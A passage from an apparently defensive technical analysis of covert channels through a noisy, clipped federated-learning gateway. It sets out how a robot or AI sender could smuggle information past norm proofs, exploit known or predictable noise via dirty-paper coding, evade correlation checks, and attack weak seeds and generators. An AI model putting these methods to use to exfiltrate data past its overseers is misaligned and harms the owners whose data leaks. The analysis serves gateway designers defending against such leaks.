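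Proving this for every number accounts for most of the computation and data sent. For an update of 262,000 numbers, Lycklama and colleagues measured 157 seconds of computation on a strong machine and 514 seconds on a weak one. The participant had to send 75 megabytes, 72 times the size of the plain update. Both time and data grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so the robot's million numbers would take about 10 minutes on the strong machine and require sending about 290 megabytes. This may be acceptable once a night, but it would be a heavy burden for phones that take part in many training rounds.

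Checking only a random sample of the numbers takes less work but is unsafe. If the server checks one number in ten, it will miss a single oversized number nine times out of ten. Even with noise added, one number that can range up to a billion in either direction carries about 29 bits, and it could also make the sum of squares wrap around.

Later systems have reduced the costs in different ways:

- *EIFFeL* (2021) can enforce any check on the hidden updates, not just a limit on length. With 100 participants, it trained a model to recognise handwritten digits in 2.4 seconds per round. But the amount of data it sends grows steeply with the number of participants.

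- Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023), in *ACORN*, commit to the whole update at once, in 256 bits, where RoFL commits to each number separately. A laptop needed less than 80 seconds for 250,000 numbers, and the proof added only about 10% to the data sent. This measurement is for a limit on the largest number in the update. The robot would also need ACORN's limit on length, since a million numbers of size 1 make a vector of length 1,000.

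- Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, deal with participants who disrupt the protocol. The server can remove them and finish in 3 rounds of communication, where the comparable version of ACORN needs 9 to 13 for 1,000 participants. The price is about 1.6 times as much computation for each participant.

*PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2023) tackles the wraparound problem more directly. Each participant splits its update into two random-looking shares, which add up to the update but reveal nothing individually, and sends them to two separate servers. The protocol first checks that the sum of squares looks small after any wraparound. If it does, the true sum is either small or at least as large as the prime. To tell which, the protocol multiplies the update's numbers by random weights of −1, 0 or 1 and adds up the results. A short update almost always gives a small total, whereas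 one whose sum of squares has wrapped round is likely to give a large one. Repeating the test makes an error very unlikely.

For a million numbers and a length limit of 1, as in the robot's case, the proof adds 0.49% to the data sent, compared with more than 1,500% for an earlier exact method. An earlier low-overhead approximate method could accept updates 50 times the limit, which would give the robot a ceiling of about 1,800 bits. *Private Inexpensive Norm Enforcement* (2024), an Internet-Draft, specifies PINE in technical detail.

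PINE assumes that the two servers do not cooperate, since together they could reconstruct the update. It sets the chance of accepting an oversized update at 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a thousand trillion. In the practical version, the random weights come from a hash of the sender's own messages, so a sender can privately try many messages until one gives favourable weights. Rothblum and colleagues advise choosing an even smaller error for this reason, which matters more when the sender is an AI system with plenty of computing power.

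The proof must also refer to the same vector that the server adds to the total. Otherwise, the sender could prove that one update is short and submit another. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) links the proof to the encrypted update. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) also ties each proof to its training round, so that a sender cannot reuse an old one. Its check allows a small tolerance because rounding can change an update's length. Rounding a million numbers to steps of 1/32,768 can increase the length by up to 1.5%, which would raise the robot's ceiling from 0.72 to 0.74 bits.

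Even a perfect norm proof limits only the length of the update, so the sender can still choose its direction. Ma and colleagues guarantee that malicious participants can affect the total only by misreporting their inputs within the permitted range. In tests by Lycklama and colleagues, a limit on length stopped an attacker from planting hidden behaviour in a shared image model in a single round. But an attacker who took part in every round could make the model memorise samples of random noise almost perfectly in fewer than 100 rounds. An attacker can therefore use short updates to put arbitrary content into the model over many rounds.

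Without noise, a short update can also carry a long message. If the robot's million numbers are multiples of 1/32,768 and the update's length is at most 1, there are enough possible updates to carry about 7 million bits. The norm proof lowers the ceiling to 0.72 bits only with trustworthy noise. Either a component outside the robot's control must add that noise after the server computes the total, or the robot must prove that it drew the noise honestly, which is harder to prove.

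## What changes when the sender or the recipient knows the noise

If the clip holds, the ceiling depends on who knows the noise. In the standard case, the ceiling rises from 0.72 bits to about 8 million bits, or one megabyte, if the recipient knows the million values that the gateway added tonight. It rises by the same amount if only the robot knows them, provided it learns them before handing over its update. The recipient's case can be shown with just subtraction and counting. The robot's case is less obvious because the clip seems to stop the robot from using what it knows. That result depends on a theorem that the information theorist Max Costa published in 1983.

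### A recipient who can subtract the noise

A recipient who knows the noise z can subtract it from the release to recover the clipped update x. This still works after the gateway rounds the release if the robot keeps its own numbers on the same grid, because rounding x + z then gives x plus the rounded z, and the recipient can compute the rounded z. Each distinct update within the clip can therefore encode a different message, so a release can carry at most the logarithm of the number of grid points in a ball of radius C in d dimensions.

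Suppose the grid has a step of 2⁻¹⁶, or 1/65,536. Each grid point sits in a small cube with a volume of 2⁻¹⁶ to the power d, so the number of points is close to the volume of the ball divided by the volume of one cube. For C = 1, this gives

bits ≈ 16d + (d/2) · log₂(2πe/d)

The second term is the logarithm of the ball's volume, and that volume is extremely small when d is large. For d = 1,000,000 the term is −7.92 million, which leaves 8.08 million bits. The cubes that straddle the ball's surface change this total by less than 0.2%. Equivalently, an update of length 1, spread evenly, has numbers of about 0.001 each, or 66 grid steps. This gives each number the equivalent of about 270 possible values, or 8.08 bits.

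At this rate the robot could leak a model with a million 32-bit parameters in four nights, instead of about 120,000 years.

The bit count does not depend on the noise scale σ, so adding more noise makes no difference if the recipient can subtract it. A coarser grid helps, since each doubling of the step removes about a million bits. A step of 2⁻¹⁰ would hardly affect the lesson, because the rounding error would still be tiny compared with the noise, but about 2 million bits would remain. Coarse rounding is therefore useful as a second defence, but it cannot make up for noise that the recipient knows.

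### Costa's theorem

A robot that knows tonight's noise, z, might try to cancel it by submitting its message minus z, but clipping prevents this. The noise has a length of about 1,000, so the robot's update would too, and the gateway would shrink it to length 1. The clipped update would cancel only about a thousandth of each noise value, and the message would shrink to about a thousandth of its original size. *Writing on Dirty Paper (Costa's Theorem)*, a textbook chapter from TU Berlin, describes the same problem for radio transmitters, which have limited power and need power in proportion to a known disturbance to subtract it.

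It would be natural to conclude that the clip makes the robot's knowledge harmless. Costa proved that it doesn't. He considered a signal that meets two kinds of Gaussian noise, one that the sender knows in advance and one that nobody knows. As Mitran, Devroye and Tarokh (2006), in *On Compound Channels With Side Information at the Transmitter*, summarise the result, the known noise costs no capacity at all, even though the sender's power is limited. The capacity is

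½ · log₂(1 + P/N) bits per number

where P is the sender's permitted power per number (the mean of the squared numbers) and N is the variance of the unknown noise. The variance of the known noise, Q, drops out of the formula altogether. TU Berlin gives an example with P = 1, N = 1 and Q = 1,000. A sender who ignores what it knows can pass about 0.0007 bits per number, whereas one who uses it can pass 0.5 bits, exactly as if the known noise were absent.

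Costa compared the problem to writing on dirty paper, where the reader cannot tell ink from stains. A writer who sees the stains can work them into the writing instead of removing them.

A robot that knows the noise can send a message even if the recipient doesn't know the noise. The two agree on a great many releases for each message, spread so widely that wherever the noise lands, at least one of them is within distance C. The robot shifts the release to that one, which the clip allows, and the recipient checks which message it belongs to.

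By the earlier count, a ball of radius C contains about 2 to the power of 8.08 million grid points. Each message needs about one of its releases in every such ball, so roughly that many messages can share the space in this way, the same number as for a recipient who knows the noise.

The ceiling of 8 million bits applies whether the sender or the recipient knows the noise. *Secret Writing on Dirty Paper* (El-Halabi, Liu and colleagues, 2011) covers channels in which the input and the known noise together fully determine the output, as they do at the gateway. In such channels, a sender who alone knows the noise has the same capacity as if the recipient knew it too. Costa's formula doesn't give this ceiling, because it ignores the grid and becomes infinite when no unknown noise is left.

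#### Possible obstacles

Several features of the gateway might seem to limit the damage, but none of them does much.

If the robot uses Costa's construction, the gateway's operators would not catch it by looking for correlations between its past updates and the noise. According to TU Berlin, the transmitted signal in that construction is statistically independent of the known noise. The robot still chooses its update to suit the noise, but only someone who knows which message it meant to send can see this.

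Replacing the gateway's Gaussian noise with another kind wouldn't help either if the robot could predict it. *Writing on dirty tape with LDPC codes* (Caire and Shamai, 2003) describes a technique that can reach Costa's limit for arbitrary interference that the sender knows in advance.

Mitran and colleagues note that Costa's method doesn't apply to a fading radio channel, where signal strength changes in ways the sender cannot foresee. That limit doesn't affect a gateway, which clips by a fixed rule and adds noise of a fixed scale. The robot may well know both the rule and the scale.

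The theorem also assumes that the sender knows the whole noise sequence before it chooses its first number. This is a strong assumption for a radio transmitter, and Erez, Shamai and Zamir (2005), in *Capacity and lattice strategies for canceling known interference*, also analyse senders who learn the interference only as they go. The robot hands over all million numbers at once, so it meets the assumption if it knows tonight's noise by then.

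The remaining obstacle is computation. Costa's proof shows that good codes exist but doesn't provide a fast way to use them. *Learning to Write on Dirty Paper* (Özyılkan, Ülger and Erkip, 2025) describes practical versions as still an active area of research, and TU Berlin considers the full method too slow for real-time radio. But the robot has hours rather than milliseconds, and it could use an inefficient scheme. One that wasted half the permitted power would lose only half a bit per number, leaving about 7.6 million bits.

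### Approximate knowledge

Exact knowledge of the noise is the extreme case. A robot might instead have a rough estimate of each value, for instance from a sensor that picks up faint electrical traces of the gateway's work, and the recipient might have another. Peng and Rajan (2008), in *On the Capacity Equivalence with Side Information at Transmitter and Receiver*, extended Costa's theorem to such cases. They give the capacity as

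½ · log₂(1 + P/(μQ + N₀)) bits per number, with μ = 1/(1 + Q/N₁ + Q/N₂)

The symbols have these meanings:

- P is the sender's permitted power per number.
- Q is the variance of the noise about which the sender or the recipient knows something.
- N₀ is the variance of any further noise about which neither knows anything.
- N₁ is the variance of the error in the sender's estimate of the partly known noise.
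- N₂ is the variance of the error in the recipient's estimate.
- μ is the residual fraction, the share of Q that still acts as noise once both have made the best use of their estimates.

If neither the sender nor the recipient has any information about the noise, N₁ and N₂ are infinite and μ is 1, which gives the ordinary capacity. If either error is zero, μ is 0 and the known noise has no effect. Costa's theorem is the case where the sender's error is zero and the recipient knows nothing.

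For the robot, all the noise comes from the gateway, so Q = σ² = 1 and N₀ = 0. The clip allows a total power of C² = 1 across a million numbers, so P is one millionth. Multiplying the capacity per number by d gives these ceilings:

| Residual fraction μ | Typical remaining error in each noise value | Ceiling in bits per update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 72 |
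| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 7,200 |
| 0 | 0 | about 8 million (limited by the grid) |

Estimating the noise has the same effect as lowering the noise scale from 1 to the error that remains in the estimate. Removing half the noise power only doubles the ceiling, so a rough estimate does limited harm, but a precise one does a great deal.

The formula treats the sender's and the recipient's knowledge the same way, and Peng and Rajan show that independent estimates add up no matter which of the two holds them. If the robot has one estimate whose error is as large as the noise itself, the ceiling rises to 1.4 bits. If the recipient has another like it, μ falls to 1/3 and the ceiling rises to 2.2 bits. With 99 such estimates between them, μ falls to 0.01 and the ceiling reaches 72 bits. A designer who finds several weak leaks from the gateway therefore has to consider them together, including those that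 reach only the recipient. Peng and Rajan assume independent errors, so repeated readings that share an error add less.

Their power limit suits the robot's case because it applies to the whole transmitted sequence, much as the clip applies to the whole update. When a message extends over many nights, the clip applies each night and is therefore stricter than their limit, so the formula still gives a valid ceiling. However, they make the important assumption that each estimate is equally good for every noise value.

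### Exact knowledge of a few values

Suppose the robot knows 10,000 of tonight's million noise values exactly and nothing about the other 990,000, and the recipient knows which 10,000 the robot knows. On average, 99% of the noise power is still unknown. Putting μ = 0.99 into the formula would give a ceiling of 0.73 bits, barely above the ordinary one.

The actual ceiling is about 114,000 bits. The robot can leave at zero the 990,000 numbers whose noise it can't predict and use its whole permitted length on the other 10,000. With d = 10,000, the earlier count gives 11.4 bits for each of these. This is more per number than when the robot knew all the noise, because each number gets a larger share of the permitted length.

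| What the robot knows | Average share of noise power still unknown | Ceiling in bits per update |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the noise power in every value | 99% | 0.73 |
| 10,000 values, each to within about 0.01 | 99% | 5,000 |
| 10,000 values exactly | 99% | 114,000 |
| One value exactly | 99.9999% | 17 |

Average unpredictability is therefore the wrong measure. If the noise on even one number in a million is predictable, the sender can pass 17 bits through that number, because it can range from −1 to 1 in steps of 2⁻¹⁶ and the recipient can read it without error. When a test report describes a noise source as 99% or even 99.9999% unpredictable, the remainder could be a slight weakness in every value or a complete failure in a few.

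The noise also has to be unpredictable in every combination of values, so checking each value separately isn't enough. A faulty generator could produce a million noise values that are each perfectly random on their own but always add up to zero. When the recipient adds up the released numbers, the noise cancels out and leaves the sum of the robot's numbers. For an update of length 1, that sum can be anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000, so it can carry about 27 bits on this grid.

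This requirement is much stricter than the one statisticians usually place on simulated noise. In most simulations, a small defect in a few values would hardly change the average of the results, but a sender trying to get information through the noise would concentrate on those values.

### What the robot may learn afterwards

Operators may want to publish the released updates, and the robot may be able to read them. If it does, it can work out the noise from earlier nights, because it knows what it handed over. Whether this is dangerous depends on how the noise on different nights is related.

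In communication theory, feedback means that the sender can see what the recipient received. *The Zero Error Capacity of a Noisy Channel* (Shannon, 1956) proved that feedback does not increase the capacity of a memoryless channel, where the noise in each transmission is independent of everything that came before. Past noise therefore doesn't help the sender predict the next noise. Feedback can show the sender what the recipient probably misread, but any correction has to go through the same noisy channel.

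Shannon's proof is for discrete channels, which have a finite list of possible inputs and outputs. The gateway fits this description if each transmission is one night's update, because computers store numbers to a finite precision and the gateway can limit their range. The clip only shortens the list of inputs. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Channel coding with feedback* (2016) confirms that the result also holds when the sender's power is limited. *Coding for the Feedback Gel'fand–Pinsker Channel and the Feedforward Wyner–Ziv Source* (Merhav and Weissman, 2018) extends it to a sender who knows part of the noise in advance. If the robot had an estimate that raised its ceiling to 72 bits, seeing past releases would not raise it further.

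Learning last night's noise doesn't raise the robot's 0.72-bit ceiling, as long as the gateway draws independent noise every night. If the noise is correlated from night to night, the robot can use past noise to predict tonight's. *The Capacity of the Gaussian Channel with Feedback* (1970) proves that feedback can at most double the capacity when Gaussian noise is correlated, and that this gain shrinks to zero as the correlation does. But the doubling applies to a higher starting capacity, because even without feedback, correlated noise lets more through than independent noise of the same strength.

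Feedback can still make messages more reliable. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a channel flips 11% of the bits it carries. Without feedback, a code needs about 3,000 transmissions to reach 90% of capacity, but with feedback about 200 are enough on average if the sender can stop as soon as the message gets through. This matters for short secrets, because a robot that sees each release can tell whether the recipient has probably guessed a yes-or-no answer correctly, and repeat the signal only when necessary. If a single bit could do harm, there is a case for keeping past releases from the robot as well.

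The robot can't use some of the most striking gains from feedback. One scheme in the MIT notes makes errors extremely rare, but only if the sender may sometimes exceed its average power, which the clip never allows. Shannon also found that feedback can increase the rate at which messages get through with no chance of error. But he showed that this rate is zero, with or without feedback, when every pair of inputs can lead to the same output, as is always the case with Gaussian noise.

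Shannon's theorem also assumes that the noise is truly random. If the gateway computes each night's noise from a fresh 256-bit seed, the robot may see the old noise values but must not learn the old seeds. If it learned one, it could pass that seed to the recipient in about 355 nights at 0.72 bits a night. The recipient could then recompute the noise for that seed's night and read 8 million bits from a saved copy of the update, an average of about 22,700 bits a night. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a million noise values computed from a 256-bit seed contain at most 256 bits of true randomness.

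### Why the recipient must never learn the noise

The robot can use knowledge of the noise only before it commits its update, but the recipient can use it at any time afterward. A year of updates takes up about 1.5 gigabytes, which costs almost nothing to store. If the noise becomes known ten years later, the recipient can subtract it and read up to a megabyte from each night's update, or about 370 megabytes from the year.

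The robot could write a message into each update in case the noise leaked later, even though nobody could read the message until then. The noise therefore has to stay secret for as long as the robot's information could do harm. For a door code, that may be until someone changes the lock, but for a product design or a person's medical history, it may be decades.

Peng and Rajan's formula does not depend on when the recipient obtains its estimate of the noise, so partial knowledge gained after an update is exported has the same effect as knowledge gained before. An old log file that recorded the noise to two decimal places would raise the ceiling on every update it covered to tens of thousands of bits.

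The safest course is for the gateway to erase the noise, and whatever it used to compute it, as soon as it has released the update. Engineers may reasonably want to keep the noise to reproduce a fault, and auditors may want it to check that the gateway added it correctly. The robot's owners may want it most of all, since removing the noise would give them the exact lesson. But anyone who holds both the noise and the release has a ceiling of 8 million bits, so if the noise is locked away for emergencies, the 0.72-bit limit lasts only until someone retrieves it.

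## Seeds, generators and what unpredictable means

The gateway needs a million fresh noise values every night, and computers rarely get that many by measuring a physical process. They usually use a pseudorandom number generator (PRNG) to compute a long stream of numbers from one short secret value, the seed. The same seed always gives the same stream, so anyone who has the seed and the gateway's code can recompute every noise value.

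### Looking random, being unpredictable and staying secret

The gateway's noise must look random, be unpredictable before it appears, and stay secret after use. Many sources of numbers have only one or two of these properties.

Statistical tests check whether numbers look random by counting how often each value occurs and searching for patterns among neighbouring values. TestU01, a widely used collection, contains 144 such tests. A linear congruential generator, one of the simplest designs, multiplies its last number by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. Tao, Doshi and colleagues note in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) that such a generator with an 88-bit internal state can pass BigCrush, the most demanding set of tests in TestU01. But anyone who knows the constants and the current state can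 compute every later number.

Physical processes can supply numbers that nobody could have predicted, though people may learn them later. In 1955 the RAND Corporation published a book of a million random digits produced with an electronic roulette wheel. Garfinkel and Leclerc point out that anyone can get a copy, so the digits are useless for privacy. They add that the wheel was statistically biased and RAND had to adjust it before publication, so an unpredictable source can still produce numbers that don't look random.

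A modern equivalent is a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes fresh random numbers at regular intervals for uses such as audits and lotteries, where everyone must be able to check the draw. Suppose the gateway took its seed from the first beacon value published after the robot handed over its update. The robot could not predict the noise, but the recipient could look up the value, recompute the noise and subtract it.

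A cryptographically secure PRNG (CSPRNG) is designed so that, without the seed, no feasible computation can distinguish its output from true randomness. Whether it protects the release also depends on what happens to the seed.

| Source of the noise | Looks random | Unpredictable in advance | Secret afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congruential generator with an 88-bit state | Yes | No, once someone has seen enough output | No |
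| RAND's printed digits | Yes | No | No |
| Public beacon | Yes | Yes | No |
| CSPRNG with its seed kept in a log | Yes | Yes, if the robot cannot read the log | Only until someone reads the log |
| CSPRNG with a fresh seed, erased after use | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What tests of the noise can detect

In *Empirical Analysis of Randomness Quality in Differential Privacy Mechanisms*, Gerolimetto Fabrello, Rossi and colleagues (2026) measured how much a poor source of randomness affects differential privacy. They used IBM's privacy library to count the people in two datasets, one with 10,000 entries and one with 10,001. They repeated each count a million times with each source of randomness and compared the spread of the noisy counts with the theoretical spread. The sources included a quantum generator, the CSPRNG in the OpenSSL library, and copies of the quantum stream in which they had manipulated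 one bit in every 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64.

The CSPRNG did as well as the quantum generator. The tests reliably detected manipulation when it affected about one bit in every 8 to 16, but did not detect it at one in 64. Forcing one bit in every four to either 1 or 0 distorted the noise badly, but only forcing it to 0 pushed the privacy loss beyond its limit. Gerolimetto Fabrello and colleagues conclude that differential privacy is robust to somewhat imperfect randomness.

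That conclusion doesn't apply to the robot, because their tests examine the overall distribution of a million answers and can't show whether someone could have predicted any particular one. A CSPRNG with a publicly known seed would have done just as well on these tests. So would a source with the right distribution that let the robot predict one noise value in every hundred, although the robot could then send about 114,000 bits a night.

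One cited theoretical result is that differential privacy can still hold when every random bit is only partly unpredictable. The result applies only to mechanisms that work by some means other than adding noise, so it doesn't help the gateway, which adds noise.

Three of the four researchers are affiliated with Random Power, the company that developed the quantum generator. Their finding that ordinary software did equally well is more credible because it goes against the company's interest. Their closing advice, that users who need strict guarantees should make sure they have high-quality entropy sources, is more in line with that interest.

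### A 256-bit seed and an 8-million-bit channel

Even a perfect generator cannot produce more randomness than its seed contains. A counting argument shows that a short seed therefore gives almost no protection against a recipient with unlimited computing power.

If someone told the recipient tonight's seed, the recipient could read up to 8.08 million bits from the release. The seed would be a hint of k bits, and such a hint cannot be worth more than k bits of information. Without it, an unlimited recipient therefore loses at most k bits. In symbols, with x for the clipped update, y for the release and s for the seed,

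I(x; y) ≥ I(x; y | s) − k

where I(x; y) is the mutual information between update and release, and I(x; y | s) is the same quantity for someone who knows the seed. A 256-bit seed removes at most 256 bits from 8.08 million, or 0.003%. To bring the capacity down to 0.72 bits, the seed would have to be about 8.08 million bits long, or roughly a megabyte. Shannon proved a similar rule for encryption, where perfect secrecy requires a key as long as the message.

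A recipient with unlimited computing power could try every possible seed and subtract the noise each one generates. A wrong seed leaves a vector about 1,400 long, because two unrelated noise vectors do not cancel. The right seed leaves the robot's update, whose length is at most 1, so the recipient could easily recognize it.

There are about 10⁷⁷ possible 256-bit seeds, far too many to try. The limit on the robot's message therefore now depends only on how much computing anyone can do, and no longer on how much information the release contains.

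### Security against feasible computation

Cryptographers justify this kind of limit with a reduction, which shows that anyone who could beat the limit could also break the generator.

If the robot tries to send the answer to a yes-or-no question through truly random noise, no recipient can guess it correctly from one update more than 84% of the time. If an efficient robot and recipient could reach 90% when the gateway uses its generator, a tester could use them to find out whether a given stream came from that generator. The tester would turn the stream into noise, run the robot, the clip and the recipient with it, and record whether the guess was right. A success rate near 90% over a thousand runs, each on a fresh part of the stream, would point to the generator. But a CSPRNG is by definition a generator for which no feasible test of this kind exists, so no efficient robot and recipient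 can do noticeably better against it than against true noise.

The same reasoning applies to longer messages, as long as the tester can check whether they arrived. In the strict sense, the covert capacity is still about 8 million bits, but no feasible method can exploit it.

Differential privacy has the same problem. Its original definition allows the adversary unlimited computing power, so a mechanism that draws its noise from a short seed doesn't strictly satisfy it. Garfinkel and Leclerc describe how Ilya Mironov and colleagues addressed this in 2009 by defining computational differential privacy, which limits the adversary to feasible computation. In the stronger of their two main versions, no feasible test can distinguish the mechanism's output from that of some mechanism that satisfies the original definition. A standard mechanism with a CSPRNG meets this requirement, because it can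 be compared with the same mechanism using true randomness.

The argument assumes that the generator is secure, which nobody has proved for the generators in use. Garfinkel and Leclerc note that people trust AES, the cipher behind many of them, because researchers have failed for decades to find a significant weakness in it. Their threat model for the 2020 US census gives the attacker unbounded mathematical skill and computing power, but assumes that the attacker cannot crack AES with a 256-bit key.

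A recipient can store releases and attack them later, so the noise must stay unpredictable to any computer that exists while the robot's message still matters, perhaps decades from now. Faster computers alone will not be enough to search 10⁷⁷ seeds, and even the best known quantum search would need about 10³⁸ steps. A new mathematical attack on the cipher is more plausible, and it would expose every stored release at once.

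### How a seed becomes known

In practice, seeds are more likely to become known through ordinary engineering mistakes than through a broken cipher.

A programmer may write the seed, or a key that determines the output, directly into the code. Garfinkel and Leclerc cite a study of hundreds of certified products that used a standard generator whose security depends on a secret key. For twelve of them, the certification documents described a fixed key in the source code. A model that wrote or can read the gateway's code would know any seed or key written into it.

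Researchers also fix or log seeds so that others can repeat an experiment. This is good scientific practice, but it is wrong for the gateway. The Census Bureau's engineers considered repeatable noise for testing their software, but decided instead to save the noisy results and reload them when they needed to repeat a later step. A gateway could likewise keep its released numbers and erase the seed, and its engineers could test the code with separate seeds on artificial updates.

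A seed can also come from too small a range. Debian's version of OpenSSL had a fault, discovered in 2008, that left the process ID as almost the only input that varied. Gerolimetto Fabrello and colleagues say this compromised millions of keys. The clock is also a poor source, because a recipient often knows roughly when the gateway ran. The following times assume a recipient who can test a trillion seeds a second.

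| Source or size of the seed | Possible seeds | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| Process number | 32,768 | Less than a microsecond |
| Clock in microseconds, when the recipient knows the second | 1 million | 1 microsecond |
| 32-bit number | 4.3 billion | 4 milliseconds |
| 64-bit number | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 7 months |
| 128-bit number | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10¹⁹ years |
| 256-bit number | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | About 10⁵⁷ years |

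The times for the larger seeds hold only if every value is equally likely. Hashing a clock reading can produce a 256-bit seed, but there are still only a million possibilities to try.

Parallel machines may share a seed by accident. Linux can save random data at shutdown and use it at the next start. Garfinkel and Leclerc point out that this fails for virtual machines cloned from one master image, because they all begin with the same saved data. If two gateways started from the same seed, they would add the same noise to different updates, and a recipient could cancel the noise by subtracting one release from the other.

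The outputs of a generator that isn't cryptographically secure can reveal its state. Python's default generator, the Mersenne Twister, has a state of 624 numbers, and anyone who sees 624 successive outputs can work out the rest of the stream. The prototype of the census privacy system used it. Most cells in the census tables are zero before the system adds noise, and the Bureau was considering publishing the noisy values, so in many cells an outsider would have seen pure noise. Garfinkel and Leclerc estimate that a run of 313 such cells could be enough to recover the generator's state and then remove the noise from every other cell. They do not consider this immediately practical, since an attacker would first have to undo the conversion from generator output to noise, but they replaced the generator anyway. The gateway also releases pure noise whenever it substitutes zeros for a missing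 update, so it should not rely on that conversion being hard to undo either.

Someone can also design a generator to be predictable to anyone who holds a secret key. Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator in a NIST standard, relied on fixed constants, and whoever chose them could have kept such a key. Researchers warned of this in 2007. In 2013 further evidence confirmed their concerns, and NIST advised against using the generator. Statistical tests would not have revealed the problem, because the output showed no practical sign of it to anyone without the key.

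The robot's owners might also keep the seeds so they can remove the noise later. A seed is only 32 bytes, so a year of nightly seeds takes up less than 12 kilobytes and is easy to copy or leak. If the gateway derived every night's seed from one 32-byte master key, leaking that key would expose the whole archive. Generating an independent seed every night avoids this, but the gateway has to erase the generator's internal state along with each seed.

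### What machine-learning libraries use

Libraries for private training generally don't use secure noise by default, because they were built for honest users who want speed and repeatable results. Opacus, a PyTorch library for training with differential privacy, has a "secure mode" that uses cryptographically secure randomness, but users have to switch it on. Kalinin and Pagh reported in July 2026 that, to the best of their knowledge, TensorFlow Privacy did not support cryptographically secure noise.

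JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, requires programs to pass the random number generator an explicit key, which makes results easy to reproduce. The default generator's key has only 64 bits, so a well-equipped recipient could try every possible key. Developers can supply better randomness themselves. Kalinin and Pagh compared noise samplers, including one from the JAX Privacy library, using both cryptographically secure and ordinary random bytes.

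General-purpose tools have similar defaults. NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, now uses a permuted congruential generator (PCG) by default, which scrambles the output of a linear congruential generator. Garfinkel and Leclerc found that many tutorials on differential privacy use either PCG or the Mersenne Twister, and advise against both for confidential data. An engineer or AI system that built a gateway from such examples could easily produce noise that looks right but is predictable.

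### Whether AI systems can predict generators

Two recent studies tested whether transformers, the kind of neural network behind large language models, can learn to predict generators from their output alone. In February 2025, Tao and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from linear congruential generators, then tested them on sequences with new constants, which the models had to infer from the earlier numbers in each sequence.

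When the modulus was the same in training and testing, the models reached 100% accuracy for moduli up to 2³². The number of outputs they needed grew roughly as the fourth root of the modulus. The task was harder when the modulus was also new, and the models then worked for moduli up to 2¹⁶. For this harder task, Tao and colleagues counted how many outputs a model needed to reach 60% accuracy.

They also worked out how the models did it. When the modulus is a power of two, the lowest binary digit repeats every 2 steps, the next every 4, the third every 8, and so on. A model can therefore look back 2ᵏ steps and copy the lowest k digits. The models then predicted the higher digits from the simpler sequence that remained. For a modulus of 2,048, a single-layer network was enough.

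In October 2025, Tao and Barkeshli moved on to permuted generators in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*. These generators hide the regular low digits by shifting, rotating and combining the bits of the state before releasing part of it.

| Generator | Largest state tested | Accuracy | Outputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congruential, fixed modulus | 32 bits | 100% | Grows roughly as the fourth root of the modulus |
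| Linear congruential, new modulus | 16 bits | 60% (chosen threshold) | Grows as the modulus to a power between 0.24 and 0.33 |
| Permuted congruential | 22 bits | More than 90% | About half the square root of the modulus |

For a permuted generator with a 22-bit state, the model needed about 1,000 outputs. In a separate test on unscrambled 16-bit generators that released only the top bit of each number, a model still predicted the next bit with 95% accuracy after 256 outputs, compared with 50% by chance. Training became difficult as the state grew. At 20 bits, a model trained from scratch reached only 4% accuracy, and training succeeded only when it started from a model trained on a smaller generator or mixed in easier examples.

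NumPy's generator has a 128-bit state. If the same relationship held at that size, a model would need about 9 × 10¹⁸ outputs, or about 74 million terabytes. Nobody knows whether the relationship extends that far, but the generators in the experiments were much smaller. The models also saw the generator's raw output, whereas a recipient sees it only after the gateway has converted it to Gaussian noise and added it to an update.

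This doesn't make NumPy's generator safe, because a conventional attack on it already exists. Tao and Barkeshli cite work from 2020 that recovers the state of the full 128-bit generator from only 64 outputs, in at most 20,000 hours of processor time, or less than a day on a thousand processors. Unlike the transformers, which could infer the multiplier, the attack has to be given it, but anyone can look it up in NumPy's code. An AI system that can write and run programs could run this attack instead of learning the pattern from examples.

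Neither study tested a CSPRNG, and Tao and Barkeshli leave that to future work. The transformers succeeded on generators with known mathematical weaknesses, so their success is not evidence against generators designed to resist every feasible attack. Predicting a generator based on AES would mean finding a weakness in a cipher that cryptographers have studied for decades.

### The cost of secure noise

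Secure randomness used to be slow enough to affect the design of large systems. Garfinkel and Leclerc estimated in 2020 that protecting the US census would take about 90 terabytes of random bytes, although the census data fit into a few tens of gigabytes. The system needs so many random bytes because it adds noise to every cell of very detailed tables, for areas as small as a single block, and most of those cells are empty.

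The engineers tried several sources of randomness. Drawing a new seed for the Mersenne Twister before every noise value was too slow. They planned to take all the randomness from a generator built into Intel's processors, which could have supplied it in about 12 minutes on a cluster of 20 machines. Outside reviewers objected that nobody could audit a generator sealed inside a chip. Linux's generator was easier to inspect, but would have needed about 8 hours because the processors in each machine had to take turns using it.

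In their final plan, each processor core would run its own AES-based generator in software, with seeds that mixed output from Intel's hardware and from Linux. If one source was weak or compromised, the other could still make the seed unpredictable. The team checked several implementations down to individual processor instructions and found errors. One library did not check whether Intel's hardware had delivered a random number, though the hardware returns zero when a request fails.

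Training large models with differential privacy requires even more randomness, because DP-SGD adds fresh noise to every parameter at every step. Kalinin and Pagh report that training VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, took petabytes of randomness. They cite a 2024 experiment in which secure noise increased training time by 74% to more than 400%. That experiment used small batches of 32 examples, so generating noise took an unusually large share of the work.

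The dithered Gaussian mechanism needs fewer secret random bits. In effect, it adds Gaussian noise to each number and then rounds the result to a coarse grid. To keep the rounding from biasing the average, it first shifts the grid by a random amount, called the dither. Only the noise has to be secret, so the dither can come from a fast public source. The program draws the grid point directly, without computing the Gaussian value, and uses only as many secret bits as it takes to decide between neighbouring points.

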